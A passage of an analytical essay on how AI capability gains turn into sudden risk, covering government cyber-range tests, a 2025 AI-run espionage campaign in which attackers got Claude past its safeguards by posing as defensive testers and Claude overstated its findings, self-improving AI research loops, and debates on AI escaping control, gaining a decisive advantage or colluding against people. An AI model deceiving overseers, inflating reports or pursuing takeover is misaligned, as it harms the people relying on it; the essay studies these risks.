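These numbers allow a rough test of the independent-steps model. If a run ends at its first failed step, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies about 97.6%. The failure rate per step therefore fell by almost exactly half between Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April. That halving took about two months instead of 4.7, which fits AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend.

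The same success rates predict that Opus 4.6 should have finished 22% of its runs and Mythos Preview 46%, but both did worse. A model with a true completion rate of 22% has about a 9% chance of failing ten times in a row, and one with a rate of 46% has about a 25% chance of finishing three runs or fewer. Neither shortfall is strong evidence alone, but both suggest that a few hard steps late in the attack stopped more runs than the average step did. Another possible explanation is that some runs ended because the tokens ran out. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit.

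With only ten runs, zero completions is compatible with a true completion rate as high as 26%, so Opus 4.6 may have been able to finish the attack occasionally. The increase from three completions to six is even weaker evidence of a real improvement, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

Failure on AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, looks more like the result of a missing skill. The range simulates an attack on the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it and got stuck in the early section on ordinary office IT, so the result did not show whether the model could handle the industrial part. The newer version completed the whole range in three of ten attempts, so it could do the later steps at least some of the time.

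### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the range that AISI reported on in December, produced no partial success rates. It simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy and followed many standard defensive practices.

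Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

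Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would, though without login credentials. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, which gave the models less to search but fewer ways in. AISI still describes the result as a minimum for what these models can do.

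GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra appeared two or three months apart. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, reported on 29 June that a small vetted group was already trying Sol, and OpenAI announced Astra in September. At a halving every 4.7 months, the failure rate per step should have fallen by about 30% between the two models, which would have raised a 10% chance of completing the whole attack to about 20%.

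Small samples are unlikely to explain the difference. If Sol also made 12 attempts, the smallest plausible change in the true success rate is from 22% to 76%. A model with a 22% rate fails 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, and a model with a 76% rate succeeds 11 times in a row about 5% of the time. Going from 22% to 76% with independent steps takes 2.5 halvings, or nearly a year at the February pace. If Sol made only five attempts, the smallest plausible change takes about 1.5 halvings, or seven months. Either way, the change was faster than independent steps and the earlier trend predict.

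A faster trend explains part of it. If step failures were halving every two months, as they seem to have done between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the gap between Sol and Astra allows for 1 to 1.5 halvings. The rest could come from the steeper climb that Zhao's estimates imply for a single task. With those values of k, going from 22% to 76% takes only 1 to 1.3 doublings of the time horizon. Together, these would fit the observed gap without a one-off breakthrough, though this explanation combines a pace from one hacking exercise with a curve from software tasks.

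A limit on effort may also have turned a difference in degree into a difference between success and failure. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Both models score 100%, so the success rate doesn't show this improvement. If Sol was slower than GPT-6 Astra by a similar factor, it may have been making progress when its runs ended.

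### Shared bottlenecks

A steep climb for one task suggests that its steps are not independent. Steps that depend on a common ability tend to succeed or fail together, and all improve when that ability does. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps on average will finish a 32-step attack 19% of the time if its failures are independent. It will finish 95% of the time if the failures all occur in the same 5% of runs, because every step relies on one ability that works in some runs and not in others.

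The common ability in Zero Energy may be skill at experimental research. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses about the network, testing them by experiment and building their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. An attacker in a network with no planted route has to discover each way forward, so this skill could help at every stage. The explanation is plausible but not established. Checking it would require comparing where Sol's runs stopped. For future models, AISI's plan to test entry from outside separately from movement inside the network should help.

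Irregular tested the same pair, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on a wider range of problems: 22 short exercises in separate skills, ten long scenarios that require a full attack from start to finish, and 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted weakness. In the short exercises, Astra did slightly better than Sol on simulated network attacks, and both scored about 50% on evading detection. The success rate at finding and exploiting weaknesses rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra. In the long scenarios, the success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

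This is the pattern that multiplication predicts. For an attack of 20 steps, say, an overall rise from 27% to 59% requires each step to improve only from 93.7% to 97.4%. But if Astra's advantage were simply a lower failure rate at every step, it should amount to about the same number of halvings everywhere, and it does not:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Halvings of the failure rate implied |
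|---|---|---|---|
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% | 1.3 |
| Real systems, Easy tier | 14% | 63% | 2.1 |
| Real systems, Medium tier | 15% | 30% | 0.7 |
| Real systems, Hard tier | 17% | 39% | 0.9 |
| Real systems, Elite tier | 0% | 0% | unknown |
| Zero Energy | no runs | every completed run | at least 2.5, if Sol made 12 attempts |

These figures are rough because each of Irregular's percentages averages over different challenges, and the last column treats all the challenges in a row as equally hard, but the unevenness is still large. Astra seems to have gained particular abilities that let it solve many of the Easy challenges but fewer of the others. Sol did slightly better on the Hard tier than on the Easy one, so the tiers, which Irregular based on predicted difficulty, are a poor measure of what is hard for a model. The zeros in the Elite tier could mean that both models lack some skill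 those challenges require, or just that the challenges need more steps than either model can complete in sequence. The zeros don't show which is true or how near the first success is.

Risk to society as a whole would rise as abruptly as it did for Zero Energy only if a single ability were enough to compromise most targets. Irregular's tests suggest that no single ability is. On real systems, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, far more than Sol's 34, but most remained unsolved.

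Evasion may be a shared bottleneck that hasn't yet been overcome. It barely improved between Sol and Astra, and a scenario that depended on a single attempt at an evasion task of the difficulty tested would succeed only about half the time. Astra averaged 59% on the long scenarios, so at least some of them can't have depended on such a task. Nobody was monitoring The Last Ones or Zero Energy either. In a network with active defenders, an intruder who can't avoid detection may fail however reliable the other steps are. Success there could stay low until evasion improves, then rise as fast as evasion does.

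## Autonomy and self-sustaining feedback

A reliable attack can still be rare if each one takes weeks of a skilled person's time. AI can remove that limit by doing more of the work, and the effect is greatest when very little human work is left. The same arithmetic applies to feedback, where one round of activity sets off the next, and so to the possibility that AI research might become self-sustaining.

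### Output per hour of human work

Suppose AI does a fraction a of the work in an operation, measured by the hours a person would have needed. Let T be the total work accomplished for each hour that a person puts in. It consists of that hour plus AI's share of the total, so

T = 1 + aT, and therefore T = 1/(1 − a).

| Share of the work done by AI | Total work per human hour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
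| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

As with step failures, the remainder is the useful quantity to track, in this case the share of the work that humans still do. Halving that share doubles the output per hour, whether the share falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

The formula has no finite answer at 100% automation, because human labour no longer limits output, but something else becomes the limit well before that point. For example, a group of hackers might be able to carry out ten operations a month unaided and afford computing power for 1,000. They would reach 100 operations a month when AI does 90% of the work and 1,000 when it does 99%. Further automation would then add nothing unless they bought more computing power. For output to rise from 10% of its maximum to 90%, the human share of the work must halve about 3.2 times, however high the maximum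 is.

Money may not limit such a group for long. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy was $168. At that price, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 unaided attacks of that kind. The group could run out of vulnerable targets worth attacking before it ran out of money.

The change is sharpest for groups with no skilled labour. If an AI does 99% of the work but the last 1% requires an expert, a group without a competent hacker gains nothing from it. Once AI can do the last 1% too, the group can suddenly do as much as its budget allows. The same is true of an AI system acting without a human accomplice.

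### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. By the formula, each operator got 5 to 10 times as much work done. In an earlier case that Anthropic identified in June, people still directed the operations.

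Some phases were more automated than that average. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and exploiting it, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for 2 to 6 hours and needed the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. At those rates, one person could oversee roughly 20 to 30 operations at once. The rest of the human effort presumably went into choosing targets, building the software that coordinated the agents, and posing as employees of security firms to persuade Claude that it was doing defensive testing.

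People also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Under the formula, output per human hour can't rise more than twentyfold if checking takes even 5% of the original work.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security critics were sceptical. Anthropic itself says that it can see only how people use Claude, so it may have missed human work done elsewhere. If people did 30% of the work, the multiplier would fall to about 3.3.

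The campaign faced limits other than labour. Its sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and over the next ten days the company banned the accounts it identified. Attackers who rent a model can therefore lose access by using it heavily, while those who run an open model on their own computers don't face that risk. The formula also measures the amount of work done rather than how much of it succeeds. An operator who can attempt ten times as many intrusions will still fail at most of them if the model is unreliable over many steps.

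### Chain reactions

Suppose that each event sets off k further events on average. One event then leads to k in the next round, k² in the round after that, and so on. If k is less than one, the total is

N = 1 + k + k² + … = 1 + kN, and therefore N = 1/(1 − k).

This is the same equation as before, with k in place of a. At k = 0.9, one event leads to ten in total, and at k = 0.99, to a hundred. Unlike a share of work, which can't exceed 100%, k can exceed one. When it does, each round is larger than the last, and growth continues until something runs out.

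The companion site to If Anyone Builds It illustrates this with nuclear fission. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. Adding a little uranium moves k smoothly from just below one to just above it. The individual neutrons behave as before, but a reaction that would have died out now grows exponentially.

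The example is correct about the final outcome, but it can give a misleading impression of speed. Here is what happens to a first round of 1,000 events:

| k | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 818 | 366 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 1,220 | 2,705 | 21 million |

At k = 1.01, doubling takes ln 2/ln 1.01 rounds, or about 70. At k = 1.1 it takes about seven rounds, and at k = 2 it takes one. Moving k from just below 1 to just above it therefore changes the eventual outcome completely but barely changes the speed of growth, and an observer might need dozens of rounds to tell whether k is above or below 1.

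The time 70 rounds take depends on the process. In a nuclear bomb a round takes about ten billionths of a second, so 70 take less than a millionth of a second. If a round takes three months, 70 take more than 17 years. In a uranium reactor, a little under 1% of the neutrons emerge seconds later than the rest, and operators keep k so close to one that the reaction can't grow without them. This slows the growth enough for control rods to stop it. Feedback produces a steep rise only when k is far enough above one or the rounds are short enough.

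### AI that improves AI

If AI speeds up AI research, better models make research faster, which leads to better models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the possible end point as a system that, given enough computing power, designs and develops its own successor, but adds, "We are not there yet."

The researcher Tom Davidson and his colleagues analyse this loop with a number called r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. (Software here means everything that improves AI apart from more computing hardware.) *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the underlying ratio as r = λ/β, using a standard economic model of research. One can write that model as

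growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β).

A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and θ is a constant. λ measures how much additional researchers help, and is below one if they get in each other's way. β measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves.

Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, so that r is above one, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If r is below one, AI still speeds up research, but each doubling takes longer.

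To see how much r matters, suppose that λ is one, that r stays constant, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in the first year | Doublings in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 1.0 | the same | 4.0 | 8.0 |
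| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 4.2 | 9.1 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 5.0 | 17.9 |

For the first year, these four worlds look much alike. By the end of the second, the last is far ahead of the others. Mathematically, it completes infinitely many doublings after about 27 months, since the lengths of the doublings add up by the 1/(1 − k) formula, with k equal to 0.89. With r at 1.05, this takes nearly eight years. In practice, r would fall as the easy improvements ran out, or growth would reach some physical limit. As with neutrons, the change at r = 1 is easy to miss when it happens.

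In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI first takes over the research, with a middle estimate of 1.2. The range includes values on both sides of one, so it doesn't settle whether the loop would accelerate or fade. They thought the resulting feedback was about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely to compress more than ten. These figures are informed guesses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed examination of the data, and concludes that returns may be high enough for this kind of growth but that the evidence is inconclusive.

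### Computing power and experiments

The calculation above assumes that AI researchers could keep making progress in proportion to their numbers without more chips. Critics doubt this because researchers eventually have to test their ideas, and experiments on large models need a lot of computing power. If a hundred times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would have a hundredth as much computing power for experiments.

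The size of the problem depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula like

Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is research output, C is computing power, L is labour, and each equals one at the start. Suppose that L rises a hundredfold while C stays the same. If ρ is 0.5, labour is a good substitute for computing power and output rises about 30-fold. If ρ is −1, the two are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. Output then less than doubles, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it.

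*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to determine whether computing power and labour are substitutes or complements, using data from four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024. They were substitutes in the basic version of its model, but complements in a version that allowed for frontier experiments growing along with the largest models. More data of the same kind probably won't resolve the disagreement. A company could learn more by cutting the computing budgets of some research teams at random and comparing their progress with that of other teams.

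*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers a survey of OpenAI staff in which the median researcher would have given up either 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to keep the best coding agents. If the two losses were equally bad, they valued a percentage point of computing power more than a percentage point of headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answer is a small piece of evidence that computing power was already the scarcer resource.

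The number of chips won't stay fixed, since companies are buying them as fast as they can. That weakens the objection, but it also makes the loop's speed depend on how fast companies build factories and data centres. Training a new model also takes time, which sets a minimum length for at least some rounds of the loop.

### How much research AI does now

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A second edition, published on 18 November, estimated that in October, agents needed no human help to complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

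Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a project were split equally between the two, and people had to redo whatever the agents failed at, AI would do 52% of the work and output per human hour would be about 2.1 times what it was without AI. Succeeding at every monitoring task would raise that multiple to only 2.7, whereas succeeding at 79% of the code-writing tasks would raise it to 4.8. OpenAI similarly said in September that the tasks hardest to automate will become the important bottlenecks.

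Other measures of AI's share of the work give very different answers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. It also gives a figure from Anthropic, which found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Putting each figure into 1/(1 − a) gives:

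| Measure of AI's share | Share | Implied work per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time at OpenAI, as a share of agent and human time | 85% | 6.7 |
| Tasks of two to four hours completed unaided at OpenAI | 46% | 1.9 |
| Headcount the median OpenAI researcher would trade for agents | 40% | 1.7 |
| Work led by Claude at Anthropic | 26% | 1.4 |

The first row is almost certainly too high, because an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. Counting lines of code has the same flaw. A writer on Redwood Research's blog guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Thomas Kwa of METR adds that faster coding can't help beyond a certain point if other work is a strict bottleneck, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. The other three rows are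 closer together, but none of them measures the share of all research that AI does. The 46%, for example, covers only the tasks researchers chose to delegate.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% could partly reflect better delegation. Even if the rise came entirely from more capable agents, two points don't determine a curve. If the failure rate keeps shrinking by the same proportion, the success rate will reach 90% in mid-2029. If the success rate follows an S-curve instead, it will reach 90% in early 2028, around the time OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

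A success rate of 46% is closer to a, the share of work done by AI, than to k. It does not mean that k is 0.46 or that the loop is halfway to sustaining itself. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much AI's work improves the next model, and how much that model then adds to the one after. A company could automate all its research and still have an r below one. Before full automation, the human part of the work also slows the loop, and at OpenAI that part includes many of the ideas. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that its coding agent had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

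METR's study of Anthropic comes closer to measuring the loop because it looked at how fast models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

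On those figures, AI's help accounts for roughly 0.7 of the 1.9, or a little under 40% of current progress. This share isn't an estimate of k, because AI could produce a constant twofold speed-up by giving researchers a fixed amount of help, with no further feedback. A speed-up that kept growing while the numbers of people and chips stayed the same would be evidence of self-sustaining feedback. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

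Outsiders can't check how near that is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Published findings can also be out of date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out nearly four months later, on 5 November. At the pace METR had measured, Anthropic's models would have made as much progress in that time as they previously made in about seven months.

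## Contests of skill and whether gradual progress gives warning

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a task's difficulty is fixed and that nobody is trying to prevent it. But many of the harms that worry people most are contests, in which an opponent resists. An intruder competes with a security team, and an AI system that tried to escape human control would compete with the people monitoring it. The result depends on the difference in skill between the two sides. Steady improvement by the weaker side may barely affect the result for years while that side is far behind, then affect it a great deal as the side draws level.

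### Elo ratings and Lermen's argument

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

| Rating difference | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −800 | 1% |
| −400 | 9% |
| −200 | 24% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +200 | 76% |
| +400 | 91% |

A gain of 400 points takes a player who is 800 behind from 1% to 9%, which spectators might not notice. The same gain takes a player who is 200 behind from 24% to 76%. These figures follow the S-curve used earlier as a simple risk curve, with the opponent's rating as the danger threshold, so in a contest the threshold moves whenever the opponent gets better or worse.

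Simon Lermen relies on this shape when he argues that AI could suddenly become dangerous. If an AI gained one IQ point a day, its intelligence would rise in a straight line, but Lermen expects that within a fairly short period it would go from sometimes being able to outwit us to reliably being able to.

He borrows examples from Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, as evidence. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for forty years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would have lost 90%. Mechanical engines improved steadily for two centuries before 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

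The chess figures are not quite consistent. Ten years at 50 points a year is 500 points. If the two sides were equally rated halfway through, the computer's expected score would have risen from 19% to 81%. Going from 10% to 90% takes 763 points, or a little over 15 years at that pace. To do it in ten years, the programs would have had to gain about 76 points a year.

Lermen is still right about the shape, but almost any institution could respond within 15 years, or within the 20 years in which the horses disappeared. At 50 points a month the same climb would take about 15 months, and at 50 points a week about 15 weeks. Two of Lermen's other examples were quicker. AI transformed programming in nine months, and Jones saw 80% of new employees' questions disappear within six months because AI was answering them. A government that needs a year to respond would have been too slow for either change.

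A modest jump in skill can also decide an even contest. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* estimates that the one notable jump in the best programs' ratings was equal to four years of progress (the wider survey puts it at a little over five). At 50 points a year, four years of progress is 200 points, which would give the improved side an expected score of 76% in a previously even match.

### How decisive an advantage is

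Elo ratings need a long record of games, and nobody has such a record for coups or large hacking campaigns. Economists who study conflict often use a formula that starts from the strength of each side instead. In its ratio form, this "contest success function" is

P = Aᵐ/(Aᵐ + Bᵐ),

where P is the attacker's chance of winning, A and B are the strengths of attacker and defender, and m is the decisiveness of the contest. If m is 1, an attacker with twice the defender's strength wins two times in three. If m is 4, the same attacker wins 94% of the time. As m grows without limit the curve becomes a step, and the slightly stronger side always wins. Elo is the case where m is 1 and strength is 10^(rating/400), so that doubling a player's strength is worth about 120 points.

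To go from a 10% chance of winning to a 90% chance, the attacker's relative strength must grow by a factor of 81^(1/m). The last column below assumes that the attacker's strength doubles every 4.7 months, as the length of hacking tasks did in AISI's February estimate, while the defender's stays the same:

| Decisiveness m | Growth in relative strength needed | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
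| 1 | 81-fold | 30 months |
| 2 | 9-fold | 15 months |
| 4 | 3-fold | 7 months |
| 10 | 1.6-fold | 3 months |

A small advantage in skill tends to be more decisive when it adds up over many rounds. Suppose two chess players play 101 games, with no draws, and only the overall winner gets a prize. A player with a 56% chance of winning each game has a 90% chance of the prize. That takes a rating advantage of only about 44 points, so a player can go from a 10% to a 90% chance of the prize by gaining 88 points, which takes less than two years at 50 points a year. In a single game, the same change in odds would take 763 points. The odds in a long struggle made up of many small exchanges could therefore shift much faster than the odds in each exchange. Luck has the opposite effect, since it gives the weaker side a chance whatever its skill.

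Nobody has measured m for a contest between an AI system and the people trying to control it. Lermen's argument requires a fairly high m, fast growth, or some of both.

### Defenders who improve too

Grandmasters were unusual opponents because they improved very little compared with the programs and had to play without a program of their own. Security teams can use AI, so the attacker's odds of success depend on the difference between the two sides' growth rates. If the attacker's strength doubles every 4.7 months and the defender's every six, the ratio of their strengths doubles only about every 22 months. With m at 2, the attacker's chance of success then takes nearly six years to rise from 10% to 90%, instead of 15 months. If both sides double at the same rate, the odds never change, however capable both become, and if the defender improves faster, the danger falls.

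In an exchange after her critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier calls taking over the world "a two-place function" because it depends on the opposition as well as on the AI, so no particular IQ makes a system capable of it. She expects a wide range of ability in which AI exceeds human experts but could not defeat humanity on its own. Some of the obstacles may have little to do with intelligence. For example, biologists told her that developing the engineered organisms in some takeover stories would require many slow rounds of laboratory experiments.

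But defenders can fall far behind if they are slow to install new tools, even when those tools are as good as the attackers'. Suppose a company installs the same AI tools as its attackers, but a year later. If strength doubles every 4.7 months, the attackers will be nearly six times as strong, and with m at 2 they will win about 97% of the time.

### The case that gradual progress gives warning

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that humanity would lose a contest with a superintelligent AI and would get no second attempt. Several critics answer that if AI improves gradually, people will first get many attempts at easier versions of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

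The philosopher William MacAskill describes the steps in a review quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post that collects critics' objections ("FOOM" is slang for an AI that improves itself at enormous speed). He thinks people would first have to align or control an AI slightly below human level, then work on the next one with that AI's help, and so on. He therefore considers it a mistake to ask whether present-day people could align a vastly superior intelligence. He adds that people would learn more from each generation about what the first superintelligent systems will be like.

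MacAskill's best guess, given in a reply to a critic, is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year. He puts a 10% to 20% probability on a much larger acceleration. Even if progress goes through many steps, each could last only weeks.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. For example, they can build small models of alignment failures and test methods for seeing inside an AI. He also expects AI to help with alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Developers can keep training for good behaviour as intelligence rises, so current methods don't require them to align a weak system and then leap to a very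 strong one.

Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* adds a way to use intermediate systems. If people can align an AI about as capable as they are, they might set up a process that preserves its good behaviour in each successor. But he can imagine people ending up powerless in a world they no longer understand, even if every individual system were almost perfectly aligned.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects failures to worsen gradually. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Barak, 2025), he predicts that if alignment were failing, harm from AI would grow roughly exponentially and people would see many bad outcomes long before extinction. In hacking, for instance, AI would match the best individual expert, then the best team, then the strongest government agency, with a noticeable interval between each. He does not assume that people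 would use the time well, and thinks that if humanity fails, it will have had many chances and missed them all.

Lermen accepts that dangerous abilities may arrive at different times, which would let researchers study each one separately. But he points out that if the ability to do AI research arrives last, for example, persuasion and hacking will have had longer to improve by then, and the complete set will be more dangerous.

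### The first system able to win

Yudkowsky replies to Barak in the comments on the same post that gradual progress still crosses a gap, from conditions where people can observe their failures and learn from them to conditions where "failure kills the observer". However small the steps, a method that people have tested only under the first conditions must at some point work under the second.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this in *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Bensinger, 2025) with a general who receives one new soldier a day. Someone claims that the general can therefore never stage a coup, but his army grows smoothly until one day it is large enough. Loyalty tests done while a coup was hopeless are not reliable evidence of what he will do when he could win. Bensinger argues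 that an AI is a harder case because the AI itself is likely to change along with its opportunities.

Soares reaches a similar conclusion in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, 2023). People can run experiments on weaker systems, but he argues that at least part of the design will rest on a theory of how the AI thinks, and that this theory will have to work on the first high-stakes attempt.

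None of this requires rapid self-improvement. Max Harms, also of the institute, points out in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025) that the book's takeover story deliberately uses an AI that cannot improve itself much. The online companion, *If Anyone Builds It*, likewise says that the speed of progress does not change the outcome, though it is a reason to act early because little time might remain after the danger became obvious.

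Yudkowsky also doubts that people would recognise gradual progress at the time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) explains his view that history may look smooth to someone who already knows which measure to plot, while the changes that matter to people at the time look abrupt. Christiano has never been certain that progress will be smooth. Bensinger reports that in 2018 Christiano gave a 30% chance of a very fast takeoff. In 2022 Christiano said that losing a bet with Yudkowsky on AI's progress in mathematics might raise this to 50%, and he lost the bet.

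In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the "first critical try" as the point when an AI first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it would succeed if it tried to disempower everyone. From then on, people can no longer rely on the AI being unable to win, so safety depends on what it chooses to do. Like P in the contest formula, this advantage depends on relative strength, so good enough defences might prevent any single AI from ever gaining it.

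### Which threshold comes first

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked what Yudkowsky's position would look like if progress were slow and continuous. In the comments on *Continuity Assumptions*, he described three thresholds that capability would still cross:

- At X, an AI could kill everyone unless people had found a way to keep it under control.
- At Y, people and their AI could carry out a "pivotal act", a single action that ends the danger, for instance by stopping anyone else from building an uncontrolled AI.
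- At Z, people can no longer understand what happens inside the AI.

Byrnes reads Yudkowsky as believing that Z comes first, then X, then Y. In that case, there would be a period when AI could destroy people but couldn't yet help them end the danger, and when they couldn't see what it was planning.

If AI capability grows continuously, AI cannot skip these levels, but it may not reach them in a safe order. Suppose that X and Y are four doublings of capability apart. The dangerous period lasts about 19 months if capability doubles every 4.7 months, and 32 months if it doubles every eight. So if defences improve only as AI does, slower progress makes the dangerous period longer. But if they improve mainly with time, as laws and scientific understanding might, slower progress means that more of them will be in place before AI reaches X.

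Kulveit replied that the idea of a pivotal act was creating the discontinuity. He said that no single AI can kill everyone today, and that he would try to keep that true by strengthening the rest of the world as AI improves. He also doubted that this would cap AI's abilities. The economy has grown enormously without any one person owning everything, and power might remain divided in the same way.

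Byrnes thought this would be very demanding. People would need defences against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, the hijacking of military hardware, attempts to trick governments into nuclear war and other threats, all before an uncontrolled AI could exploit a gap. Some of these attacks may be easier to carry out than to stop. Laws and public opinion would restrict the defenders but not the AI. Defenders might also be unable to trust their own AI. For example, to protect nuclear weapons from an AI hacker, an army might have to give another AI full access to the computers that control the weapons, which Byrnes did not expect any army to do.

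He allows that people would probably survive if one defence came late, unless it was the one against self-replicating nanotechnology. Even then, if each of ten defences is 90% likely to be ready in time, independently of the others, there is a 26% chance that two or more are late. The defences would not really be independent. AI that sped up one would probably speed up the others, but a political failure could delay them all.

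Carlsmith thinks Kulveit's aim is worth pursuing and possibly achievable for any single AI. He is less hopeful about groups of AI systems. The best defence against a superintelligent hacker may be another superintelligent AI, and the best monitoring and military defence may also rely on superintelligent AI. If enough of those systems cooperated against people, the systems meant to defend people would be taking part in the attack. Preventing the systems from coordinating would help, although Carlsmith notes that people could also lose control to many systems that grabbed power separately within a short time.

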